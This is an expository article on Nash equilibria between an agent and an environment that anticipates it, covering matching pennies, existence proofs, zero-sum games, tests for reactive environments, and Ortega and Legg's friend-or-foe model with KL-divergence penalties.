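# Nash equilibrium between an agent and an environment that anticipate each other

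## What it means for an agent and its environment to anticipate each other

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions. In its simplest model, an agent has a list of available actions, and an environment turns each action into an outcome. The agent should take the action with the best outcome. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write this as $\arg\max_a f(a)$, the action $a$ that maximizes the function $f$, and compare it to playing a video game. The game takes in button presses and puts out pixels. A player may not know which game is running, but the game works the same way whatever the player thinks about it, so the player can imagine each possible button press and pick the best.

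Many environments act on what they expect the agent to do. A penalty taker, for example, faces a goalkeeper who has watched the taker's earlier kicks and dives where the next one seems likely to go. The best corner to aim at depends on where the keeper will dive, which in turn depends on how the taker chooses corners. Game theory, the mathematics of such choices, has a standard answer called the Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each side, in which each is best against the others.

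### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game that shows the difficulty. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) describes a version in which Alice and Bob each hold a penny, and at every tick of a clock both show one side of it. If the sides match, Alice wins Bob's penny, and if they differ, Bob wins Alice's. Here, Alice is the agent and Bob is her environment.

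| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice shows heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Alice shows tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff, the amount she gains, and the second is Bob's. (Some versions pay the winner 1 and the loser 0. The same strategies are best in both.)

An *action* is a single move, such as showing heads. A *strategy* is a player's rule for picking actions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, call it a policy. "Always show heads" is a pure strategy. A *mixed strategy* picks actions at random with set probabilities, such as a 70% chance of showing heads. A *strategy profile* lists one strategy for each player.

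Let $p$ be the probability that Alice shows heads and $q$ the probability that Bob does. A profile is then a pair $(p, q)$. If the two players draw their actions independently, the pennies match with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$, and Alice's expected payoff, her average winnings per round, comes to

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

Bob's expected payoff is the same number with the sign reversed.

A *best response* is a strategy that does as well as any other against a given strategy of the other side. The formula implies that Alice should always show heads if Bob is more likely to show heads ($q > 1/2$), and always show tails if he is more likely to show tails. If $q$ is exactly one half, every strategy gives her an expected payoff of zero, so every strategy is a best response. Bob should always show the side that Alice shows less often, and if she shows both equally often, every strategy is a best response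 for him too.

### Two perfect predictors

Suppose now that each player can predict the other. This creates a puzzle that doesn't arise when only Bob can predict, because he then works out what Alice will show, shows the opposite, and takes a penny every round.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) models both players as deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. Because Alice's program is deterministic, it definitely shows either heads or tails. If it shows heads, Bob's program predicts this and shows tails. Alice's program predicts that and shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it showed heads. Assuming tails leads to a contradiction in the same way. The table shows this more quickly, because every cell has a loser who would have shown the other side if they had foreseen the other player's action.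 No pair of definite actions is therefore possible if both players predict correctly and act on their predictions.

Alice's and Bob's programs can't settle the matter by running each other. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, Alice's program runs Bob's program running Alice's program, and so on, and neither ever returns an answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points to a similar regress in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by asking what Westley thinks Vizzini thinks. Stopping the regress at some depth doesn't help, because the answer depends on the depth. If we start by guessing that Bob shows heads, then Alice should show heads, so Bob should show tails, so Alice should show tails, so Bob should show heads, which was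 the original guess.

The economist Ken Binmore had made the general point decades earlier in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote. He imagines machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play. A universal machine, which can run any program from its description, can predict another machine in this way. But Binmore writes that it cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

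Giving both sides more computing power does not solve the problem of mutual prediction. Fallenstein and colleagues consider players with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given ordinary program will ever stop. Such a player can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, another player with the same oracle.

### The equilibrium

Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise. In *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, von Stengel (2022) states the assumption that the other player may know the probabilities but not the action drawn. Bob can therefore know everything about how Alice chooses without knowing which side of the penny she will show.

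The formal definition comes from Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*. A finite game has $n$ players, a finite set of pure strategies for each, and for each player $i$ a payoff function $u_i$. A mixed strategy is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, with one number for each pure strategy. Write $s$ for a whole profile and $(s; r_i)$ for the profile that results when player $i$ alone switches to $r_i$. Then $s$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

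$$u_i(s) = \max_{r_i} u_i(s; r_i).$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while all the others keep theirs. Nash assumed that the players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions.

Nash also gave a condition that makes equilibria easier to find. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it, so the mix is a best response only if every one of those pure strategies is too. A player who randomises in equilibrium must therefore be indifferent between the pure strategies in the mix.

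In matching pennies, the argument about perfect predictors has already ruled out any equilibrium in which both players use pure strategies. They also can't be in equilibrium if only one of them randomises. If Alice always shows heads, Bob's only best response is always to show tails, and the other cases are similar. Both players must therefore randomise, so each must be indifferent between heads and tails. Alice's expected payoffs are $2q-1$ from heads and $1-2q$ from tails, which are equal only when $q = 1/2$. Bob's indifference similarly requires $p = 1/2$. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time and breaks even on average.

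Alice's indifference determines Bob's probability of showing heads, so changing her payoffs can change his play without changing hers. Suppose a bystander gives Alice two extra pennies whenever both players show heads, so that this outcome now pays her 3, while Bob's payoffs stay the same. In the new equilibrium, Alice still shows heads half the time, because that keeps Bob indifferent, but Bob shows heads only a third of the time. (Heads now earns Alice $4q-1$ and tails $1-2q$, and the two are equal at $q = 1/3$.) Someone who treated Bob as a fixed part of the environment would wrongly predict that Alice shows heads more often and that Bob plays as before.

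An equilibrium strategy is also best only against the other side's equilibrium strategy. If Bob shows heads 60 per cent of the time in the original game, Alice's half-half mix still earns her nothing on average, while always showing heads would earn her a fifth of a penny per round. Pavlovic and colleagues start their paper from the observation that it is easy to avoid losing at matching pennies but hard to take every chance to win.

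An *epsilon-Nash equilibrium* is a profile in which no player could gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing strategy alone. This looser notion is useful because players who learn or compute with limited precision often cannot reach an exact equilibrium. If Alice shows heads 51 per cent of the time and Bob half the time, Bob could gain 0.02 pennies per round by always showing tails, and Alice could gain nothing. The smallest epsilon for which this profile is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium is therefore 0.02.

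### Why an equilibrium always exists

Matching pennies has an equilibrium if the players can randomise. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that the same is true of every finite game.

The proof uses the set of all strategy profiles. In matching pennies this set is a square, with $p$ along one side and $q$ along the other. Nash says that one profile "counters" another if each strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. This maps each profile to the set of profiles that counter it. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself, which makes it a fixed point of the map.

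At the corners of the square, where both players use pure strategies, the map follows the same cycle that defeated the two predictors. Both showing heads leads to Alice showing heads and Bob tails, then to both showing tails, then to Alice showing tails and Bob heads, and then back to the start. At the centre of the square, every strategy is a best response for both players, so the map sends the centre to the whole square, which includes the centre itself.

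For the general case, Nash used a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which guarantees a fixed point under two conditions. First, the set assigned to each point must be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. This holds because a mixture of best responses is itself a best response. Second, the map must have a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of profiles approaches a limit, and profiles that counter them also approach a limit, the second limit must counter the first. This holds because expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities. The argument fails without mixed strategies, because only the corners of the strategy space, which are the pure strategies, would remain.

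The 1951 paper has a second proof, which replaces the set-valued map with an ordinary function. Take any profile and, for each player and each pure strategy, compute how much the player would gain by switching to it, counting losses as zero. Then shift each player's probabilities towards the strategies with positive gains. If $g_{ia}$ is player $i$'s gain from switching to pure strategy $a$, the new probability of $a$ is

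$$s'_i(a) = \frac{s_i(a) + g_{ia}}{1 + \sum_b g_{ib}}.$$

When both players show heads for certain, for example, Alice can't gain by switching, so her strategy doesn't change. Bob would gain 2 by switching to tails, so his probability of heads drops from 1 to 1/3.

This function is continuous, and by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous function from a set of this shape into itself has at least one fixed point, meaning a point that it maps to itself. Any such point must be an equilibrium. Among the pure strategies that a player uses, at least one does no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any of the player's other gains were positive, the denominator would exceed one and the probability of the strategy with zero gain would shrink. Probabilities don't change at a fixed point, so all the gains are zero and no player can improve by switching strategies alone.

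Neither proof describes how players would get to an equilibrium. Nor does either show that there is only one.

### Zero-sum games

In one class of games both of those gaps matter much less. A two-player game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses, as in matching pennies. Its central result is the minimax theorem, which dates from von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*. If $u$ is Alice's expected payoff, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two mixed strategies, then

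$$\max_{s_A} \min_{s_B} u(s_A, s_B) = v = \min_{s_B} \max_{s_A} u(s_A, s_B).$$

The left side is what Alice can secure if she must announce her strategy first and Bob picks his reply to hurt her most. The right side is what she gets if Bob must announce first. By the theorem, the order makes no difference, and the common number $v$ is the value of the game.

If Alice and Bob can use only pure strategies, the outcome depends on who must announce first. Alice loses a penny if she must announce "heads" or "tails", and wins one if Bob must. With mixed strategies, the order no longer matters. If Alice announces that she will play heads with probability $p$, her expected payoff against Bob's best reply is $-|2p-1|$, which is highest, at zero, when $p = 1/2$. The same calculation from Bob's side also gives zero. At this equilibrium, Alice does no worse if Bob knows her strategy.

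This is why the zero-sum case is easy. Alice does not need to predict Bob. She can look for the mix with the best guaranteed payoff, which means choosing probabilities to maximise a number $u$ such that the mix earns at least $u$ against each of Bob's actions. Von Stengel shows that this is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem for which fast methods exist. In matching pennies the constraints are $2p - 1 \geq u$ and $1 - 2p \geq u$. Adding them gives $u \leq 0$, and $p = 1/2$ achieves $u = 0$. Bob's problem is to minimise the most Alice can earn. It is the dual of Alice's problem, and the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that both have the same optimal value.

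Having several equilibria also matters little in a zero-sum game. Nash noted that each player gets the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, and he added in his 1951 paper that the equilibria are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of Alice's forms an equilibrium with any of Bob's.

Outside this class both properties can fail. In one of Nash's own examples, both players receive 1 if their choices agree and lose 10 if they do not. In two of the game's three equilibria the players choose the same option, and in the third each tosses a coin and gets −4.5 on average. If Alice plays her part of one agreeing equilibrium and Bob plays his part of the other, both lose 10, even though each choice belongs to an equilibrium. Here Alice needs to know what Bob expects of her, and she cannot work that out from the payoffs.

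### The other player as part of the environment

We can describe Bob either as another player or as Alice's environment. To Alice, he is like a machine with two buttons, "heads" and "tails". If he shows heads with probability $q$, then pressing "heads" wins with probability $q$ and pressing "tails" wins with probability $1-q$. She could not tell from her winnings and losses whether a person or a slot machine produced them.

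Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, make this precise with what they call a *subjective environment*: everything that one player faces, with the other players folded in. Take the rules of the game, plug in the other players' strategies, and average over whatever the player does not see. For a single round with two players, suppose the rules give Alice the observation or reward $e$ with probability $\sigma(e \mid a, b)$ when she takes action $a$ and Bob takes action $b$. Her subjective environment is then

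$$\sigma_A(e \mid a) = \sum_b s_B(b)\, \sigma(e \mid a, b).$$

In a longer game, Bob's strategy can depend on what has happened so far, which means Alice faces an environment with memory. This is still an ordinary environment in the decision theorist's sense, so all of single-agent decision theory applies to her.

The same construction works for Bob, whose environment includes Alice. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which each player's strategy is optimal in that player's subjective environment. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is circular, because Alice's strategy must be optimal in an environment that contains Bob's strategy, which must in turn be optimal in an environment that contains hers. The existence proofs show that every finite game has at least one such profile. Fallenstein and colleagues object that classical game theory still needs a list of the players,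 though physically a player is no more special than a rock or a cloud. As a remedy, they propose the reflective oracle, an idealised device that lets programs reason about one another without contradiction.

In this construction, Alice's subjective environment depends on the game and on Bob's strategy but, as Wyeth and colleagues point out, not on her own strategy. Bob can respond to what she has done in earlier rounds, but his strategy stays fixed while she considers changing hers. That assumption is no longer safe if Bob has read her source code or is himself running a copy of it, because if Alice's strategy were different, Bob's might be too. Demski and Garrabrant list environments that contain copies of the agent, or trustworthy predictions of it, among the open problems of decision theory. The definition of equilibrium ignores such links and requires only that each side's strategy be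 the best response to the other's current one. This leaves open when an equilibrium is the right answer for both sides.

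## Telling whether an environment reacts to the strategy or only to the actions

Before looking for an equilibrium, an analyst has to decide whether the environment belongs in the game as a player. A goalkeeper who has studied the penalty taker does. A slot machine with fixed odds doesn't, because although it responds to the arm that a player pulls, it gives every player the same odds.

An environment is *reactive* if its behaviour depends on the agent's strategy and not only on the actions the agent has taken. The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, rules this out because the probability of the next state, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues) adds the agent's policy $\pi$ to get $T(s' \mid s, a, \pi)$, and does the same for the reward.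 ("Newcomblike" refers to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent who faces a good predictor.) Such environments may be common. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recommendation systems, whose users adapt to what they know of the system.

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) uses "reactive" more broadly, for an environment whose output depends in any way on past observations and actions. This would include a slot machine that runs out of coins.

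### Four slot machines

*Modeling Friends and Foes* (Ortega and Legg, 2018) illustrates the difference with four two-armed bandits (slot machines with two arms). In each round, the machine secretly places one reward behind one of its arms. The agent pulls one arm and gets the reward if it is there.

They try two strategies for 1,000 rounds each. One flips a fair coin every round to choose an arm. The other pulls arm 1 for 500 rounds and then arm 2 for 500 rounds. Both strategies pull each arm about 500 times, so they should earn about the same against a machine with constant odds.

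Each machine has default probabilities $Q(z)$ of placing the reward behind arm $z$, and shifts them according to the agent's probability $p_z$ of pulling that arm:

$$P(z) \propto Q(z)\, e^{\beta p_z}.$$

The rule comes from a model that penalizes departures from the default. The *inverse temperature* $\beta$ sets how far the machine moves from the default and in which direction. A positive $\beta$ moves the reward towards the arm the agent is likely to pull, and a negative $\beta$ moves it away.

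All four machines have the default $Q = (0.4, 0.6)$. For the machine with $\beta = 1$, in the 500 rounds when the agent is certain to pull arm 1, the weight on arm 1 is $0.4 \times e \approx 1.09$ and the weight on arm 2 stays at 0.6, so arm 1 gives a reward with probability $1.09/1.69 \approx 0.64$. In the other 500 rounds, the same calculation gives 0.80 for arm 2, so the fixed strategy averages 0.72. Against the coin, both weights are multiplied by the same factor, which cancels, so the machine stays at its default and the coin averages $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.5$, whatever $\beta$ is.

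| Machine | $\beta$ | Arm 1 pays, if always pulled | Arm 2 pays, if always pulled | Fixed strategy's average | Coin's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, indifferent | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B, friendly | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| C, hostile | −1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| D, very hostile | −2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

These gaps are too large to be luck. Over 1,000 rounds, the coin's average has a standard deviation of about 0.016, and the smallest gap in the table is 0.22.

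The fixed strategy's results alone also suggest that the odds are not constant. Exactly one arm pays in each round, so with constant odds the payout rates of the two arms would add up to one. They add up to 1.45 for machine B and 0.25 for machine D.

An agent that mistakes a reactive machine for an indifferent one can choose a worse strategy. Suppose an agent explores machine D by flipping coins and finds that arm 2 wins 60 per cent of the time. It concludes that it should always pull arm 2, and from then on it wins only 17 per cent of the time, when it should have kept randomising. Against machine B, the same conclusion would have been right, because always pulling arm 2 wins 80 per cent of the time there, but the agent's reasoning would still have been wrong.

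### A test for reaction

Comparing average rewards works here because both strategies pull the arms equally often. Ortega and Legg also propose a more general test, which uses the *conditional mutual information* between the agent's strategy $\pi$ and the environment's move $z$, given the agent's action $x$:

$$I(\pi; z \mid x) = \sum_{\pi, x, z} P(\pi, x, z) \log_2 \frac{P(z \mid x, \pi)}{P(z \mid x)}.$$

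This sum measures how much knowing the agent's strategy would help an observer guess where the reward was placed, if the observer already knew which arm the agent pulled. If the environment responds only to actions, knowing the strategy doesn't help, so the fraction is always one and the sum is zero. If the sum is positive, some information about the strategy must have reached the environment by a route other than the action.

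If a rigged machine waits for the pull and then moves the reward to the other arm, the agent never gets the reward. The machine still scores zero on this test, because the action alone determines where the reward goes. Randomising doesn't help against this machine, but it does help against machine D, which has to place the reward before the agent draws an action.

Suppose the agent flips the coin in half of all rounds, always pulls arm 1 in a quarter of them, and always pulls arm 2 in the remaining quarter. The mutual information is then zero for machine A, about 0.04 bits per round for B and C, and about 0.13 for D. B and C have the same value although one helps the agent and the other hurts it. The test therefore detects a reaction and gives some idea of its strength, but an analyst has to look at the rewards to learn its direction.

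The test needs a record of the strategy as well as the action in every round, and usually only the agent or its designer knows the strategy. It also needs the environment's move, which is easy to infer here because a losing pull of arm 1 means the reward was behind arm 2. In other settings, the move may stay hidden. The agent has to use more than one strategy, because a strategy that never changes can't be correlated with the environment's moves. The same action must also occur under different strategies, so that the environment's moves can be compared across strategies with the action held fixed.

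Sample size also matters, because an estimate of mutual information from finite data is almost never exactly zero, even when the true value is. In the example above, the estimate for the indifferent machine would average about 0.0014 bits with 1,000 rounds of data, which is small enough to ignore. With 30 rounds it would average roughly 0.05 bits, more than the true value for machine B.

### Estimating how friendly the environment is

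An agent that accepts the reaction rule can also estimate $\beta$. The coin shows the default $Q$, because the machine has nothing to react to. $\beta$ can then be estimated from a predictable strategy, because under the rule, always pulling arm 1 multiplies the odds that the reward is behind arm 1 by $e^\beta$. For machine B these odds rise from $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$ to $0.64/0.36 \approx 1.81$, a factor of 2.72, so $\beta$ is 1.

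*Reactive bandits with attitude* (Ortega, Kim and Lee, 2015) describes an agent that infers during play how its environment reacts to its strategy. The machines it plays have a single "attitude" parameter, which runs from fully adversarial through indifferent to cooperative. The agent starts with a probability for each possible attitude and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as rewards come in. It chooses its play by Thompson sampling, drawing one attitude at random from its current beliefs and playing the best strategy against it. The agent tries different strategies while it is unsure and settles on one as evidence builds up.

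Suppose an agent knows that $Q = (0.4, 0.6)$ and considers the four machines equally likely. It pulls arm 1 ten times, as a fixed strategy, and wins twice. Its probability for machine C rises to 52 per cent, with 27 per cent for D, 21 per cent for A and less than 1 per cent for B.

If the agent doesn't know $Q$, however, it can infer very little about the machine's attitude from the same ten pulls. An indifferent machine that places the reward behind arm 1 a fifth of the time would produce the same results as machine C. The agent can tell the two apart only by changing its strategy. It must also assume that $Q$ and $\beta$ stay fixed while it gathers data. Ortega and Legg point out that their model describes a single round, and that learning from many rounds requires an extra assumption of this kind.

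### How the tests can go wrong

An experiment can miss an environment's reaction to a strategy if the environment can't tell which strategy is in use. Bell and colleagues describe an autonomous car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day, so they treat it the same either way. In the experiment, careful driving prevents accidents and makes journeys only slightly longer. The manufacturer then deploys careful cars everywhere. Other drivers learn that these cars always give way, so they start cutting in. Journeys take much longer than expected from the experiment, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

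The experiment is flawed because it varied the action but not the strategy. Randomising between two styles every morning is one mixed policy, and the other drivers were responding to that policy throughout. To detect a reaction to the strategy, the manufacturer would have to keep each style long enough for drivers to learn it, for example by using one style per city for a year.

Drift can cause the opposite error, making an indifferent machine look as if it reacts to the strategy. Suppose the machine's odds change over time independently of the player, so that arm 1 pays 70 per cent of the time in the first 500 rounds and arm 2 pays 70 per cent of the time in the next 500. The fixed strategy from the example would earn 0.70 against this machine and the coin would earn 0.50, almost exactly the pattern of friendly machine B. The usual remedy is to switch strategies many times in random order,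 so that drift is unlikely to line up with the switches.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, built a detector on this principle for prediction models. A bank that approves a certain kind of loan may attract more applicants of that kind, but the mix of applicants also changes for unrelated reasons. Their method divides the cases into groups, temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary label for each group, and swaps the labels after a set number of cases, called the trial length. If predictions influence the data, groups should grow or shrink depending on their current label. A statistical test then compares the changes under correct labels with those under incorrect ones.

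In simulations where a prediction made similar cases rarer, the method raised an alarm in all 50 runs when the effect was fairly strong, in half of them when it was ten times weaker, and in 10 per cent when there was no effect. Across all experiments, the false alarm rate ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. Longer trials generally made detection easier, but not when sudden outside changes came more often than the labels swapped. A group of cases drifting across a boundary during a trial could also cause the detector to err.

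Gower-Winter and colleagues also found that the signal fades once the model and its data have settled into a stable state, because the reaction no longer changes anything. A system already at equilibrium can therefore look like one that doesn't react. The method also requires deliberately making wrong predictions, which a bank or hospital may be unable to justify. The evidence is still artificial, because the researchers found no real data with a known reaction and instead added one to existing data sets. The detector worked almost perfectly on two of these and failed on a third, a credit card data set in which only 0.17 per cent of cases were fraudulent.

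Memory is harder to correct for than drift. Suppose each arm of a two-armed machine has its own store of coins, which refills slowly. An agent that always pulls arm 1 will empty its store, while one that chooses between the arms at random won't. The mutual information between strategy and payout is then positive, even though the machine has responded only to past pulls. An analyst can correct for this by comparing only rounds with the same history $h$, which means measuring $I(\pi; z \mid x, h)$. This takes far more data, since there are 256 possible histories even if the machine's behaviour depends only on the agent's last four choices and whether each one won.

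The correction also gives a score of zero to an opponent who works out the agent's habits from its past moves, because that opponent's behavior depends on the history too. The analyst may have wanted to detect such an opponent.

### Does an environment ever see a strategy?

One objection to this distinction is that a strategy is a rule inside the agent, and only the agent's actions are visible from outside. An opponent receives one move after another, just as a slot machine does, so it's unclear how either could respond to anything else.

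Ortega and Legg say that a reactive environment has privileged information about the strategy, which it may have gained from past experience or by "spying". Both happen, but they need to be treated differently.

An experiment with rhesus monkeys shows how the first works. The monkeys played matching pennies for rewards against a computer, which used three programs in turn. The first program picked at random with equal probabilities. The second searched the record of the monkey's choices for patterns over up to four previous rounds and exploited any bias it found. The third also looked for patterns that involved the monkey's earlier rewards. *Neural correlates of economic game playing* (Krueger, Grafman and McCabe, 2008) reports that the monkeys kept favouring one side against the random program, which did not reduce their expected reward. Against the second program they moved to an even split,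 although each choice still depended on the one before. Against the third, their choices became less predictable from the previous one.

*Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (Harré, 2018) measured the change using between 28,000 and 70,000 rounds per monkey and program. While the computer checked only for patterns in the choices, the previous round gave more and more information about a monkey's next choice. For one monkey, this information reached almost one bit, the maximum for a choice between two sides. It fell once the computer also checked for patterns involving rewards. The computer saw only actions and their results, but how well it played against the monkeys still depended on their strategies.

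An environment that inspects the agent's strategy doesn't need any past play. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in situations that never arise. An agent's exact action probabilities may be hard to work out from its source code, but Bell and colleagues note that the environment can always estimate them by sampling. The first round separates inspection from learning through past play, because if the environment's opening move changes with the agent's strategy before the agent has acted, the environment can't have learned the strategy from play against that agent.

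The objection is therefore partly right. An opponent who learns only from past moves is an ordinary environment with memory, like Bob in a longer game. This description is better if the agent knows the opponent's rule and can keep track of the history, because the agent can then anticipate the opponent's next move. Otherwise, it may be more useful to treat the opponent as reacting to the agent's long-run habits. An environment that inspects the agent has to be described as reacting to the strategy, because no rule that takes only past actions as input will reproduce its behaviour.

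### The view from the other side

Ortega and Legg then ask the same question from the environment's side. Suppose Bob sits inside the slot machine and decides where to put the reward, while Alice pulls the arms. To Bob, Alice is the environment, and he can ask whether she reacts to his strategy.

If Alice isn't trying to win, or can't work out how, she pulls the arms with the same probabilities wherever Bob tends to put the reward. Bob would call her indifferent. If she is a better player, she favours the arm he favours. Suppose she reacts by the same rule as the machines, with an even split as her default and an inverse temperature of 10. When Bob puts the reward behind arm 2 in 60 per cent of rounds, she pulls arm 2 about 88 per cent of the time and wins 58 per cent of rounds instead of 50. If he switched to favouring arm 1, she would switch too, so it would look to Bob as if she could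 anticipate him.

In doing this, Alice helps Bob if he wants to give the reward away and exploits him if he wants to keep it. She behaves the same way in both cases, so "friendly" and "hostile" describe how the two players' goals fit together, not a trait of one player.

Alice's best strategy now depends on Bob's, and his on hers, which is why Ortega and Legg look for something like a Nash equilibrium.

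Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) formalize the symmetry in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. They define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, and an environment as a function from histories to probabilities of observations, so swapping the two labels turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. They also define an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations influence its actions, and its *empowerment* as how much its actions influence its observations. They prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity, so in a game between Alice and Bob, how much Bob can influence Alice equals how much she responds to him.

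This result concerns moves rather than strategies and doesn't involve goals, so the environment can be any machine, even one that nobody would say is trying to achieve something. An equilibrium also requires some measure of success, since a response can't be called best without one. Bell and colleagues make a related point about their own model, in which other drivers may respond irrationally to a timid car. They conclude that some reactive environments are awkward to model as games.

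### The friend-or-foe room

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments for reinforcement learning, was an early attempt to find out whether learning programs cope with this difference. In one environment, the agent starts in a room with two boxes, one containing a reward. The room has three versions, distinguished by colour. In the white room, the reward is placed at random. In the green room, a "friend" estimates the agent's next choice from its past choices, giving more weight to recent ones, and puts the reward in the box the agent is most likely to open. In the red room, a "foe" makes the same estimate and puts the reward in the other box. An agent should therefore stick to one box in the green room and randomise in the red one.

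Two well-known algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, trained separately in each room for a million steps. Both did well with the friend in most runs. With the foe, A2C learned to randomise and came close to the best possible result for an agent without memory. Rainbow normally chooses a single best action and makes random moves only to explore. It learned to walk into a wall until one of these random moves sent it to a box. This worked until the training schedule cut random moves to 1 per cent, after which it did poorly.

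The test shows whether an algorithm can learn a suitable strategy for each room, not whether it can tell a friend from a foe. The agents trained in one room at a time, so they never had to work out which kind of environment they were in, and A2C could succeed just by learning that predictable behaviour earned little reward. The foe also learns only from past choices, so an agent that remembered its own choices could calculate the foe's estimate of which box it would open, open the less likely one, and find the reward every time.

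## Writing the agent and the environment as two players with limited power to react

The four slot machines are special cases of a general model. Ortega and Legg treat the agent and the environment as two players in a one-shot game, in which each player chooses a strategy once. Each player starts from a default strategy and is penalized for moving away from it, which limits how far it can react to the other.

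### The parts of the game

The agent picks an action $x$, the environment picks an action $z$, and the agent's payoff is the utility $U(x,z)$. With a slot machine, for example, $x$ is the arm the agent pulls and $z$ is the arm that hides the reward, so $U(x,z)$ is 1 if the two arms match and 0 if they don't.

The default strategies $Q(X)$ and $Q(Z)$ describe what the players would do if they knew nothing about each other, and $P(X)$ and $P(Z)$ are the strategies that they actually choose. The model measures how far a chosen strategy departs from its default by the KL divergence,

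$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. Small departures are cheap. With natural logarithms, moving from an even split between two arms to 60:40 gives a divergence of 0.02, moving to 90:10 gives 0.37, and always choosing the same arm gives 0.69. If the default gives an action no chance at all, the divergence of any strategy that uses the action is infinite, so the player can never adopt it.

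The objective combines the expected utility with both costs:

$$J = \sum_{x,z} P(x)P(z)U(x,z) - \frac{1}{\alpha} D(P(X)\,\|\,Q(X)) - \frac{1}{\beta} D(P(Z)\,\|\,Q(Z)).$$

The agent has a positive inverse temperature $\alpha$ and chooses $P(X)$ to maximize $J$. The sign of $\beta$ determines what the environment does with $J$.

### The sign and size of beta

If $\beta$ is positive, $J$ is a concave function of $P(Z)$, so it has a single highest point, which the environment chooses. Both players then maximize $J$, which makes the environment friendly.

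If $\beta$ is negative, the last term of $J$ changes sign and $J$ becomes convex in $P(Z)$, with a single lowest point that a hostile environment chooses. The last term now raises $J$ when the environment departs from its default. Since a hostile environment is trying to lower $J$, this term penalizes it for reacting, as it does a friendly environment when $\beta$ is positive.

Each unit of divergence from its default carries a penalty for the environment of $1/|\beta|$ units of utility, which is half a reward at $\beta = -2$ and a twentieth of a reward at $\beta = -20$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit and the environment stays at its default. The same is true of the agent, so $\alpha = 0$ (read as a limit, since the formula divides by $\alpha$) fixes $P(X)$ at $Q(X)$. Ortega and Legg used $\alpha = 0$ in the bandit example to see how each machine reacts to a given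 strategy.

### Best responses

Suppose the environment's strategy is fixed. The agent's expected utility from action $x$ is then $U(x) = \sum_z P(z)U(x,z)$, and the agent has to maximise

$$\sum_x P(x)U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

over probabilities that sum to one. If $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $P(x)$ to zero gives

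$$U(x) - \frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} + 1\right) - \lambda = 0.$$

So $\log (P(x)/Q(x))$ equals $\alpha U(x)$ plus a number that is the same for every action. Taking exponentials, and repeating the argument for the environment with $U(z) = \sum_x P(x)U(x,z)$, gives the two best responses:

$$P(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\alpha U(x)}}{N_X}, \qquad P(z) = \frac{Q(z)\,e^{\beta U(z)}}{N_Z}.$$

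$N_X$ and $N_Z$ are the constants that make the probabilities sum to one. Each player has only one best response because of the curvature of $J$. A reward behind arm $z$ pays out exactly when the agent pulls that arm, so $U(z) = p_z$ and the second formula is the slot machines' reaction rule.

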